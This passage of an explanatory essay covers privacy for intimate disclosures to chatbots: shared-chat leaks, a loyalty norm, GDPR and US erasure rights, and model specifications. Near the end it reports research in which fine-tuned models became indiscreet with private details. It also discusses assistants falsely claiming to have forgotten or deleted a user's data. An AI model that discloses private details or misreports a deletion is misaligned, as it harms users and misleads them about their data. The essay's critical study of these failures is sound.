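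*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) examines what people had exposed in this way. Search engines had listed many of the shared chats, and web archives had saved copies. In August 2025 the researchers collected 102,627 shared chats and analysed 100,342, mostly from ChatGPT. The platforms had given users little guidance about privacy when introducing the sharing feature. After a public outcry, the platforms began removing the links from search results.

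The researchers kept only what users had typed. Software searched it for recognisable items such as email addresses and phone numbers and replaced them with codes. A language model then looked for less obvious disclosures. It found private information in 8,131 chats, or 8%. The most common kinds were locations and personal details such as names, family circumstances and jobs. The researchers rated about three quarters of the problems as low risk and 247 as critical, including passwords and identifiable health records. Health information accounted for 327 problems, roughly one for every 300 chats.

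Mollaeefar and colleagues call their total a lower bound, because people thought these chats were fit to share and probably say more in chats they keep private. They also didn't count religion or sexual orientation, and their list has no category for an affair. But their method could have inflated the total. Its results matched human experts' judgments 77.5% of the time, and if it wrongly flagged only 4% of the harmless chats, nearly half of the 8,131 in the total would be harmless. The study shows that people published private things by sharing chats, but it gives only a rough idea of how many.

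It also suggests where to put a safeguard. In conversations of more than 15,000 characters, 60% of the private details came in the last quarter. The researchers think people may become less cautious as a chat goes on, though users may also give more detail once the advice becomes specific. Either way, someone who creates a link to share a useful early answer may forget the private details she wrote later.

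Mollaeefar and colleagues recommend scanning a chat before the user shares it. The application could also offer to share a single answer instead of the whole conversation, so that Ruth's sister can read the advice about the marriage without seeing the part about the drinking. It could keep the shared page out of search engines and make the link expire.

### A norm of loyalty

A company can follow every rule described so far and still use a disclosure against the person who made it. Jennifer King told the US Congress, in testimony that Christakis cites, that general-purpose chatbots are designed to maximise engagement and have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' well-being above the business. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first. Applying that duty to everything an assistant does would be a large change.

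A narrower norm of loyalty would cover only what people disclose to get help. The company could use such a disclosure to help the user, but not to sell her things, persuade her on someone else's behalf, or keep her as a customer. The norm resembles the Catholic rule against using a confession to the penitent's detriment. The argument for the norm is that confiding in someone gives them a lot of power. Ruth has told the company when she is weakest and what she is ashamed of, and she couldn't easily tell if it used that knowledge to influence her. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Axios that, without strong protections, "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist."

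Showing Ruth an advertisement for wine because she has started drinking again would plainly break the norm. The norm should also exclude an advertisement for a rehabilitation clinic, although that case is harder to judge because she might need one. The clinic would appear because it had paid, while a free support group in the next street would be left out. If she asks for treatment, the assistant can list the options on their merits.

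Persuasion needs a similar limit. An assistant can try to persuade Ruth to see a doctor, because that is the help she came for. The norm forbids using her shame to win her support for a political cause or to talk her out of a complaint against the company.

Using these conversations to keep Ruth as a customer is the most difficult case, because an assistant's good memory helps people and also gives them a reason to stay. One test is whether Ruth would want a feature if the company earned nothing from her staying. She might well want the assistant to remember her plan for the weekend. If she tried to cancel, she wouldn't want the company to ask who she would talk to the next time she wanted a drink.

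Survey support for this norm is uneven. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom considered their chats sensitive. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how worrying that was. The scenarios varied at random in seven ways, including the recipient, the topic of the chats and the purpose. Participants were more accepting if someone had asked for their consent, anonymised the chats or removed identifying details. The purpose made no detectable difference, even between advertising and research.

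That result is a problem for a norm based on purpose. But the scenarios involved giving chats to an outside organisation, and people may have disliked that so much that the reason hardly mattered. They might judge differently if the company that received the confession used it for its own ends. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, which Christakis cites, just under 29% of Americans accepted the use of health information for training, and only 5% accepted selling or sharing it for purposes such as targeted advertising. Purpose seems to matter there, although the second question also involved other companies. Neither survey asked about loyalty directly, so the company's power over someone who has confided in it remains the better argument for the norm.

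### What the companies reply

Companies have three good reasons for wanting to use some of this data. The first is safety. The loyalty norm allows a company to scan chats for signs of danger and have people check what the software flags, because the purpose is to protect the user or a possible victim, not to sell to users, persuade them or retain them. But a company that keeps a chat for safety shouldn't then use it for advertising. Christakis recommends separate controls for safety, training and product analysis, which companies often group together as "improvement".

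Product quality is a more difficult case. If companies trained only on chats about spreadsheets, their assistants might respond badly to the next person who writes what Ruth wrote. Real conversations can reveal mistakes that invented ones miss. But a company could get many of these conversations by asking users a few days later whether they would contribute a particular chat. The people who agreed wouldn't represent everyone, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to refuse. For intimate chats, it is reasonable to accept a somewhat less representative sample to avoid training on the confession of someone who never noticed the switch.

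The remaining argument is that advertising pays for free access. Christakis reports that OpenAI lost close to $8 billion in 2025, when only about 5% of its weekly users paid. When Anthropic mocked chatbot advertising during the Super Bowl, Altman replied that Anthropic served "an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI needed to reach billions who couldn't pay for a subscription. He has a point, because some people may have only a free assistant to talk to at 2 a.m.

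But the norm of loyalty doesn't forbid advertising. If Ruth asks for a pasta recipe, the company could show her an advertisement for saucepans based on that request alone, without using her confession or any memory or old chat that contains it. OpenAI already offers a switch that limits advertisements to the current conversation, so it could make that setting the default for everyone on the free plan. It would earn less from each advertisement if personalised ones sell better, but it could still use the remaining revenue to pay for free access.

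## What does data-protection law let a user take back?

Legal rights are harder to withdraw than advertising settings or retention periods, which a company can change when it likes. People in the European Union have the broadest set of these rights, so suppose Ruth lives in Dublin. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers any company that offers its services to people in the Union, even if the company has no office there.

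Under the GDPR, what Ruth can take back depends mainly on the company's legal reason for holding her words. Regret doesn't affect her rights, so she doesn't have to explain that she was ashamed or had been drinking, and being ashamed doesn't entitle her to anything more.

### The company's reasons for holding the chat

Under Article 6, a company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. It can rely on its contract with Ruth for whatever it has to do to provide the service, such as answering her messages. It can also rely on her consent, or on its own legitimate interests, as private companies often do when they collect training data from the web. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, lists three conditions for using this last basis in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026).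 The company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that purpose, and the person's own interests must not override the company's. The same conditions apply to training on chats if the company relies on legitimate interests.

| Basis | Example | How Ruth can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Keeping the chat so that she can reread it | Ask for erasure once it is no longer needed |
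| Consent | Saving health topics because she switched them on | Withdraw consent at any time |
| Legitimate interests | Training on chats unless the user opts out | Object, for reasons to do with her own situation |
| Legitimate interests, for direct marketing | Choosing advertisements from her chats | Object, without giving a reason |

Article 7 of the GDPR requires a company to make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. But withdrawing consent doesn't make the company's earlier use of the data unlawful. If Ruth lets the assistant save notes about her health on Monday and withdraws consent on Friday, what the company did with them on Wednesday stays lawful. From Friday the company has to stop using the notes, and it has to erase them if she asks and it has no other legal ground for keeping them.

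Article 9 also prohibits companies from processing special category data, which includes data about health or a person's sex life, unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Ruth's relapse is health data, and the affair concerns her sex life. Her self-contempt might count as health data if it reveals something about her mental health, but a low opinion of herself on one bad night may not. A company that wants to train on the chat would therefore need her explicit consent or one of a few exceptions that fit badly, such as those for health professionals bound by secrecy and for information that the person has plainly made public.

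Applied strictly, Article 9 may also require the assistant to get Ruth's explicit consent before it can discuss her drinking at all, because a contract is not among the article's exceptions. A company could argue that she consented by typing the confession and asking for help. If that argument failed, the company would have to interrupt her with a consent form, which might drive her away. Asking once, when she opens the account, would be kinder, provided the company asks separately for consent to use what she says to help her, to remember it and to train models on it.

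### Purposes and defaults

The principles in Article 5 of the GDPR come closest to requiring restraint. A company must collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. It must hold only the data those purposes need, keep it accurate, and stop storing it in a form that identifies people once the purposes no longer require it.

These principles could stop the assistant from using Ruth's relapse in her cover letter, but that depends heavily on how the company words its purposes. If it says that it keeps notes "to personalise your experience", using the relapse in a cover letter arguably fits that purpose. KC and colleagues observe that the legal idea of a purpose captures only part of contextual integrity. Article 6 of the GDPR requires a company that wants to use data for a new purpose to weigh the link between the old purpose and the new one, the setting in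 which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and any safeguards. Most of these factors would weigh against using the relapse in job applications, but the test applies only if job applications count as a new purpose.

Article 25 is more useful to Ruth because it governs defaults. Unless she chooses otherwise, a company may process only the data that each specific purpose requires, which limits how much it collects, how long it stores the data and who can see it. Helping her with recipes and cover letters does not seem to require a stored account of her affair. A company could reply that its single service is an assistant that knows its user, which requires keeping everything she tells it. But if that argument worked, any company could avoid Article 25's limits by describing its product broadly enough. The article therefore gives good legal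 support to a memory gate that leaves out intimate disclosures by default.

### Ruth's erasure request

Suppose that Ruth decides to use her rights. She could write to the company:

> Please send me a copy of everything you hold from my conversation on the night of 14 March, including any notes about me. Then please erase it all, tell anyone you passed it to, and stop using it for training and advertising.

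The user asks for a copy of her data first because the company can't show her what it has already erased. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to the copy and to know what the company uses the data for, how long it plans to keep it, and which recipients, or kinds of recipient, have received it. Article 17 entitles her to erasure if one of several grounds applies, for example that the company no longer needs the data, that she has withdrawn the consent it relied on, or that it processed the data unlawfully. Article 19 requires the company to tell recipients about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. She identifies the chat by its date, so she doesn't need to mention the affair or the drinking.

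The company has to reply without undue delay and within one month. If the request is complex, the company can take two more months, but it has to tell her about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. It can't normally charge her. If it refuses, it has to explain why within one month and tell her she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

The GDPR doesn't prescribe a form for erasure requests, so typing "Please forget what I told you last night" to the company's own assistant could count as one. The company must also make it easy for people to use their rights. It is unclear whether a chat message starts the one-month deadline for responding, but a prudent company would have the assistant treat a retraction as a possible legal request and offer to submit it.

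If the company has reasonable doubts about who is asking, it can request proof of identity. That matters to Ruth because a suspicious husband would want a copy of everything. If the company sends the file to anyone who is logged in, the right of access becomes dangerous for her. The company should ask for a passcode or other proof before exporting intimate chats, even though this slows her own request.

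| What the company holds | What Ruth can expect | Why the company might keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript | Erasure | A legal claim, or a duty under European or national law |
| A saved note | Correction if it is wrong, or erasure | The same reasons |
| A chat flagged for danger | An explanation, and perhaps erasure | The company still needs it to protect someone |
| A copy detached from her account | Possibly nothing | The company can't tell which copy is hers |
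| A set of training data | Removal, if the company can find the chat | It has detached the chat from her identity |
| A trained model | Unsettled | It may not count as personal data |

Under Article 11, if a company can show that it can't identify someone in its data, that person's rights of access and erasure don't apply unless they supply information that identifies them. To have one of Google's detached review copies erased, Ruth might have to describe her confession to the company in enough detail for someone to find it. Detaching the chat protects her from a curious reviewer but makes the chat harder to erase, so a company should let people withdraw a chat before it goes to reviewers.

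Article 17 has exceptions for free expression, legal duties, public health, certain archiving and research, and legal claims, but not for improving a product. If the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for training and Ruth objects, it can keep using her data only if it shows compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for a legal claim. It would struggle to show that her confession was indispensable when it has millions of other chats.

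Article 18 of the GDPR lets a user, in certain cases, require a company to restrict her data, which means the company can store it but do little else with it. One such case is when the company no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim. If a chat contains her only dated record of a partner's threats, she can ask the company to keep it for that purpose alone.

### Does "fears failure" count?

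Suppose the assistant had written "Fears failure" about Ruth, who never used those words, in a note much like the one Dash and colleagues found. She may want that note erased more than anything she typed, because it reads like a judgment of her.

The note is personal data. The GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice applied it to opinions in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an Irish accountancy exam. The court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. An assistant's comments about Ruth's character are hard to distinguish from the examiner's comments.

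She can therefore see the note and ask for its erasure. Correcting it is harder because no fact can establish whether she fears failure, but Article 16 would let her add her own statement. The right to move data to another service, in Article 20, covers only what she provided herself, so a company could leave the note out of an export to a rival assistant. This limit may suit her better, since she probably would not want another service to receive someone else's judgment of her.

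Whether a note is also special category data depends on what someone could learn from it. "Fears failure" probably reveals too little, but "Avoids the pub on Fridays" could reveal the relapse. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly disclose the official's sexual orientation, and that Article 9 applied. KC and colleagues conclude that a machine's inference about someone's health can be special category data in the same way. This reasoning is hard to limit, because a sufficiently capable system could infer something intimate from a shopping list. A workable reading would depend on what the company's own system has inferred or is likely to infer, since the company can check that.

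### A reform that has not yet become law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening some of these rules through the "digital omnibus", a package that would amend the GDPR and several other laws. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. Final talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Parliament planned to do that in February, but on 7 December Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from a Swedish business federation, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused after a split in its largest political group. The omnibus has therefore not changed any of the rights Ruth has used so far.

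The Commission had proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data someone could use to identify a person would not always count. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states kept the existing definition. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that they did agree to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interest, even without first replacing names with codes, though people would keep their right to object.

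The campaign group noyb considers this much more drastic. noyb's *AI*, published two days after the agreement, describes a new article under which using personal data in the context of AI, including data that people typed into chats long ago, would generally count as an overriding legitimate interest. The member states added references to the right to object and to companies' general duties, but noyb correctly points out that both would apply anyway. Its claim that companies could use the data "with virtually no restrictions" goes too far, because the right to object restricts companies when people use it. That right would do little for Ruth if she had forgotten her account. Today a company has to weigh her interests before it trains on her chat. If the law presumed that the company's interests outweighed hers, she would have to find out about the training and object.

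Two other proposals would matter to her. One would let AI developers process special category data that ends up in their systems incidentally. In *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EU's own data-protection supervisor welcome the aim but ask for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a system's life. The scope matters because a diagnosis that happens to appear on a web page is incidental, but a company that invites people to talk about their lives can expect intimate disclosures and shouldn't be able to call them incidental.

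The other proposal would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right. The two bodies accept the aim, but not the suggestion that a request is abusive if the person has some purpose other than data protection. They are right, because a person can have a very good reason that has nothing to do with data protection. For example, Ruth might want a copy of her chat to show that her partner had threatened her.

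### Confessions absorbed into a model

No court or regulator has settled in general whether Ruth can take her words back from a model that a company trained on them. The first open question is whether the model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store any, because it holds only numbers that describe how fragments of text relate to one another. On that view, people's rights would cover a system's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself.

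The European Data Protection Board rejected any such blanket answer in Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) explains that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To qualify, it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into the model or obtain their data by querying it. A model that outputs Ruth's confession when someone types her name fails this test. If what she said only adjusted some of the model's numbers, the model may pass, and it would then contain no personal data of hers to erase.

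If the model fails the test, the company needs a legal basis for holding it as well as for having trained it. This matters when someone withdraws consent, because the past training stays lawful but the company still holds the model. Ruth could therefore argue that the company must remove her data from the model even though it trained on her chat lawfully. Her argument follows from the text of the GDPR, but KC and colleagues note that it is unclear how anyone could fully exercise a right to erasure over information encoded in parameters. They hold that memorising someone's data needs a legal justification from the start, and that the harm grows as the data becomes easier to extract or to use elsewhere. This middle position fits Ruth's case better than either extreme, because a faint trace that nobody can extract does her less harm than the note that spoils her cover letter.

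If a company trained its model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, restrict its use of the data, have it erase part or all of a dataset, or order it to retrain the model, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* says that if the company then makes the model anonymous, the earlier breach should not make later use of the model unlawful, provided that use involves no personal data. A regulator could still punish the breach itself. But a company could train first and argue later that the result is anonymous, and Ruth, who can't inspect the model, would find that hard to dispute. The burden of proof should stay with the company, which can run the extraction tests.

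The EDPB has since taken a more relative view of anonymity in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* explains that, under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Applied to models, this could leave Ruth with a claim against the company that trained on her chat and still has her account records, but not against a stranger who has only the model.

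The draft on web scraping could help people who published a chat through a shared link. The EDPB suggests that developers exclude from scraping websites that structurally contain certain types of data. A site full of shared chatbot conversations is a good candidate for exclusion.

Since January 2025, California's privacy law has specified that personal information can exist in an AI system that is capable of outputting it. For such systems in California, that rules out the Hamburg data protection authority's argument that language models don't store personal data. But the law doesn't explain how a company should delete one person's information from a model, and machine unlearning can't yet guarantee deletion.

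### What regulators have done so far

The clearest European case concerns the companion app Replika. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered the app's American maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and it found that the app had no working age check. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine. It concluded that, at the time of the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing people's conversations and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka had said that it excluded children but had no means of doing so, and the checks it added later still had flaws. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained the model behind the app.

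The case shows that a regulator can act quickly, since the order came long before the fine. It did less for individual users, because a fine goes to the state and a ban on processing doesn't erase what they have already disclosed. Users who were attached to their companions may even have experienced the ban as a loss.

Foreign companies can also dispute that the law applies to them, and a right of erasure does little to help users if the company that holds their chats won't respond. When the Garante questioned the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek in January 2025, they answered that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't cover them. The Garante disagreed and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

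Most large American AI companies have a European base in Ireland, so Ruth's complaint would probably go to the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, which has taken an interest in memory and agents. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, announced that the regulator had been engaging in recent weeks with several global technology companies about such tools and related model training. This engagement can improve a product before millions of people use it, but it happens in private, so Ruth can't easily learn what the companies promised.

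### If Ruth lived in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so Ruth's rights would depend on her state and sometimes on how a company described its chatbot.

| Law | What Ruth gets | The main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Deletion of information the company collected from her | Broad exceptions, and doubt about inferences |
| California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 | Notice that she is talking to AI, and a procedure for suicidal users | No right to delete anything |
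| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Deletion of health data, including guesses and backups | The affair isn't health data |
| Utah's mental-health chatbot law, HB 452 | Limits on selling her words or using them for advertising | It covers only therapy-like chatbots |

Under California's general privacy law, a company has 45 days to answer a deletion request and can take another 45. It can refuse if it needs the information for certain internal uses that the customer would reasonably expect, which gives it more room to refuse than the European exceptions do. Loomba and Leong note that the law treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, and California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people have a right to see them. But the right to deletion covers information a company collected *from* the person. The company's own software produced "fears failure", so Ruth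 could read the note and still face an argument about whether the company had to delete it. Californian legislators could close this gap by changing "from" to "about".

Washington's law, by contrast, expressly covers health information that a company infers by algorithm. The company must also pass a deletion request on to those it shared the data with and delete the data from its archives, though it can take up to six months to clear backups. People can sue under the state's consumer-protection law. For the relapse, this right is arguably better than the European one because it covers copies in such detail. The law doesn't cover the affair, and it covers the self-contempt only if that disclosure reveals something about her mental health.

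The two chatbot laws have other aims. California's, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Utah's, in force since May 2025, applies to chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy. Suppliers of these chatbots may not sell users' messages or use them to choose advertisements. This rule is closer to the loyalty norm than anything in the GDPR, because it restricts the use of a confession regardless of what the user agreed to. But it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant, even when Ruth uses it as a therapist.

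At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 it reached a $7.8 million settlement with BetterHelp, an online therapy service that had promised to keep people's health information private and then shared it with Facebook and others for advertising. The same year, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its voice assistant, Alexa. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings for years and, when parents asked it to delete them, had failed to remove written transcripts from all its databases, the same fault as when an AI assistant deletes a conversation but keeps a summary of it.

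The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app, also covered trained models. The company had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. The settlement required it to delete those pictures and the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. The remedy shows that an authority can order a whole model deleted without waiting for machine unlearning. Such an order is easier to impose on a small photo app than on an assistant with hundreds of millions of users.

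Deception cases depend on a broken promise. If a company openly tells users it trains on their chats, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, which is harder. American law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, while the GDPR limits what they can do even if they disclose it.

China's internet regulator proposed more direct rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Providers would have to let users delete their chat histories and would need separate consent to train models on users' conversations. The consent requirement is stricter than the reform that EU governments now support.

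### When a court orders a company to keep everything

European law makes an exception to the right to erasure for data needed in legal claims, and American courts can order a company to preserve evidence. On 13 May 2025, in the New York Times case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve even the chats that users had deleted. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were likely to erase the evidence, so the order covered great numbers of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. The judge turned down a user who tried to intervene on privacy grounds.

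OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but the dispute over old ones continued. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The publishers are looking for copied articles, and a protective order limits what they can do with the chats. But the contents of a confession could still identify its author, as with the detached chats that reviewers read.

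Such an order conflicts with a Dublin user's right to erasure. Article 17 lets a company keep data that it has a legal duty to keep, but the duty must come from EU or member-state law, so an American court order doesn't qualify. The company would have to rely on the separate exception for legal claims, which isn't limited in that way. It should interpret that exception narrowly, because Ruth's affair is unlikely to help anyone prove copyright infringement.

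Courts could reduce the harm by asking for a sample of chats at the start of a case, so that the company can keep deleting the rest. If a judge orders a company to keep everything, the company should tell users immediately, beside the delete button, because someone who believes a chat has been deleted may talk more freely the next time.

### Other people, and children

Ruth's confession is also about her lover and her husband. She doesn't break the GDPR by discussing them, because it exempts purely personal or household activity, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the assistant. In principle, both men have the same rights against the company as she does, and Article 14 requires it to inform people whose data it got from someone else. The company can skip this if informing them would take disproportionate effort, and it obviously should, because a letter telling Ruth's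 husband that an AI company had received information about him would be a disaster.

An access request from the husband is more difficult. Suppose he asks the company whether any user's chats mention him. Article 15 gives him a right to know whether it holds data about him, but answering yes would give Ruth away. The GDPR protects other people's rights when a company hands over a copy of the data, but its text doesn't extend that protection to confirming that the data exists. The company has a better reply under Article 11. It can't tell which of the many men with his name appears in which chat, and it doesn't have to gather extra information just to find out. An index of everyone users had mentioned in confidence would be more dangerous than the chats themselves. The company should answer him from his own account and explain that it doesn't search other people's.

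The lover has a stronger claim over the assistant's memory than over Ruth's transcript. The transcript is her account of her own life, and erasing his part would destroy hers too. A saved note that names him is much less useful to her, so if he could show that it existed, the company should erase it or remove his name.

The GDPR gives children one right that comes close to recognising regret. Under Article 8, an online service that relies on consent needs a parent's agreement if the child is under 16, though member states may lower that age to 13. Article 17 adds a separate ground for erasure when a company collected the data while offering an online service to a child. The reason given in the preamble is that a child may not fully understand the risks and may later want the data removed, even as an adult. A woman of 25 could rely on this to erase what she told a companion app at 14. It is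 hard to see why the same reasoning should not cover disclosures made by adults, since Ruth at 2 a.m. was hardly better able to weigh the risks.

In the United States, federal law lets parents of a child under 13 review the information an online service has collected from the child and have it deleted. That is sensible for most data, but a twelve-year-old may have told a chatbot that she thinks she is gay, or that her father hits her, and the parent who asks for the chats may be someone who should not read them. For a similar reason, the GDPR's preamble exempts preventive and counselling services offered directly to a child from the need for parental consent. A company could let parents delete a child's intimate chats without being able to read them, and have a trained person check the chats for signs of abuse first, so that a violent father couldn't destroy evidence against him by having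 them deleted.

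## How can a model be trained to show restraint?

Ruth will probably never send an erasure request for most of what she tells an assistant. What happens to those disclosures depends partly on the software around the model and partly on habits the model learned in training. Once a model can continue text, developers can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of good replies. They can also score its replies and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Before either method can teach restraint, the company has to decide how it wants the model to behave.

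### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI revised the Model Spec, the document in which it publishes its aims, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The German trade site KIberblick describes the revised version's section on memories, past chats and files in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). OpenAI's model should not use or mention such material "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and never let a guessed preference override an explicit instruction. For example, if Ruth asks for a blunt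 opinion of her CV, the model should not soften it because of a note that she is fragile.

The Spec adopts contextual integrity by name. In OpenAI's example, a user who has told the model she is pregnant asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The same rule would keep Ruth's relapse out of her cover letter. But this example is easy, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Suppose the pregnant woman wants to persuade her manager to cancel a work trip. The pregnancy is her best argument, but she may not have told anyone at work. The Spec's general advice to state the assumption or ask in sensitive or unclear cases would help here.

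OpenAI's position on silent influence is less clear. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows silently or naturally when it can. According to KIberblick, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should explain fully and accurately how it used context if they ask. But Ruth wouldn't know to ask about jobs missing from a list unless she already suspected something.

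The Spec also discusses regret, though its example is an angry email, not a confession. The model may point out that the user might regret sending the email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". By the same reasoning, an assistant that expects Ruth to regret her confession could tell her at 2 a.m. how to keep the chat out of memory, but it shouldn't delete the chat because it guesses she will want that later.

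OpenAI's rules address honesty about retractions but leave much else open. According to KIberblick, the model may not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that this is true. An earlier update, in August, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. These rules forbid a false "I've forgotten it". But when a user writes "forget I said that", none of the principles that KIberblick lists covers whether the model should delete the fact, stop using it, or only explain where the settings are. They also don't settle whether a retraction still holds when the user later asks a question that the fact would help to answer.

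Anthropic's equivalent document is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules. That emphasis has an advantage with intimate disclosures, because good character may cover cases that nobody thought to write down. A tactful person, for example, doesn't need a rule about job applications to keep quiet about a friend's relapse. But a model can't use tact to determine whether a deletion succeeded. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a model follows a rule, such as never confirming a deletion it hasn't verified, than whether it has good character. Even a model that relies mostly on judgement therefore needs some firm rules for handling retractions.

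Writing down the aim is also much easier than training a model to meet it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles.

### How sympathetic training can make a model indiscreet

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that training a model on sympathetic conversations, an obvious way to prepare an assistant for someone like Ruth, can make it worse at keeping secrets. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 3,000 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of conversations about emotional situations. The examples contained no obvious breaches of privacy. The researchers then tested the models on PrivacyLens, 493 scenarios in which a model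 has to judge whether passing on someone's details would be appropriate.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 24% and GPT-4.1-mini's by 20%. These are relative falls, so a model that had answered 90 of 100 scenarios correctly would answer about 68 correctly after a 24% fall. Training on customer-support conversations caused falls of 17% and 19%. Training on school mathematics problems made almost no difference, so fine-tuning didn't in itself damage discretion.

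A company that ran only the usual tests of safety and general ability could have released a more indiscreet model without knowing it. After the empathetic and customer-support training, the models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%, and their scores on common-sense questions stayed level or improved.

To look for a cause, the researchers generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and paired each one with two answers that solved the task equally well. In the "helpful" answers, the assistant decided for itself which of the user's emails, files and logs to draw on. In the control answers, it asked the user before looking at them. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the helpful answers and another on the control answers.

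The helpful training reduced accuracy on PrivacyLens by 70% on average, and by 98% for GPT-4o-mini. On CIMemories, which tests whether a model brings up facts from earlier sessions where they don't belong, accuracy fell by 15% on average. The control training changed the results by less than 1.5%. Nothing in the helpful answers was improper. A personal assistant may well look in your calendar to book a meeting, for example. But the models seem to have learned the much broader lesson that they may use whatever they can see.

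Other training data had similar effects. When the researchers added irrelevant details about the user, such as age and occupation, to the empathetic conversations, GPT-4o-mini's fall in accuracy grew from 24% to 33%, even though the assistant in those conversations never misused the details. Training on computer code that printed a program's internal values also reduced accuracy by about a fifth. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned to display a person's private details by default, as the code did with a program's values.

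The researchers also studied one model, Llama 3 8B, which processes text through a series of layers. At each layer, they measured whether the model favoured withholding a private detail or revealing it. The original model showed no clear preference in the early layers and strongly favoured withholding near the end. The version with helpful training showed no clear preference through most of the layers and favoured revealing by the end.

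They then calculated, for each layer, the direction in the model's internal numbers that separated discreet answers from indiscreet ones. They compared this direction before and after training using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two directions are the same and −1 means they are opposite. For common-sense questions, the directions hardly changed. For privacy, the similarity fell in the later layers and reached −0.75 in the last one. In this model, at least, training had nearly reversed the distinction between discreet and indiscreet answers. The analysis used only 50 scenarios, so this account of the mechanism is plausible but not established.

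The newest of the six models in the study, GPT-4.1, is two generations behind the GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI released in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The study also tested only one kind of training, in which a model imitates example answers, and used narrow sets of examples. A large company mixes many kinds of data and can include examples of discretion. The result may apply more directly to a small company that fine-tunes an existing model on supportive conversations to make a companion app. Such a company should test for privacy again after fine-tuning, because the original model's good results may no longer hold.

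### Scoring what an answer gives away

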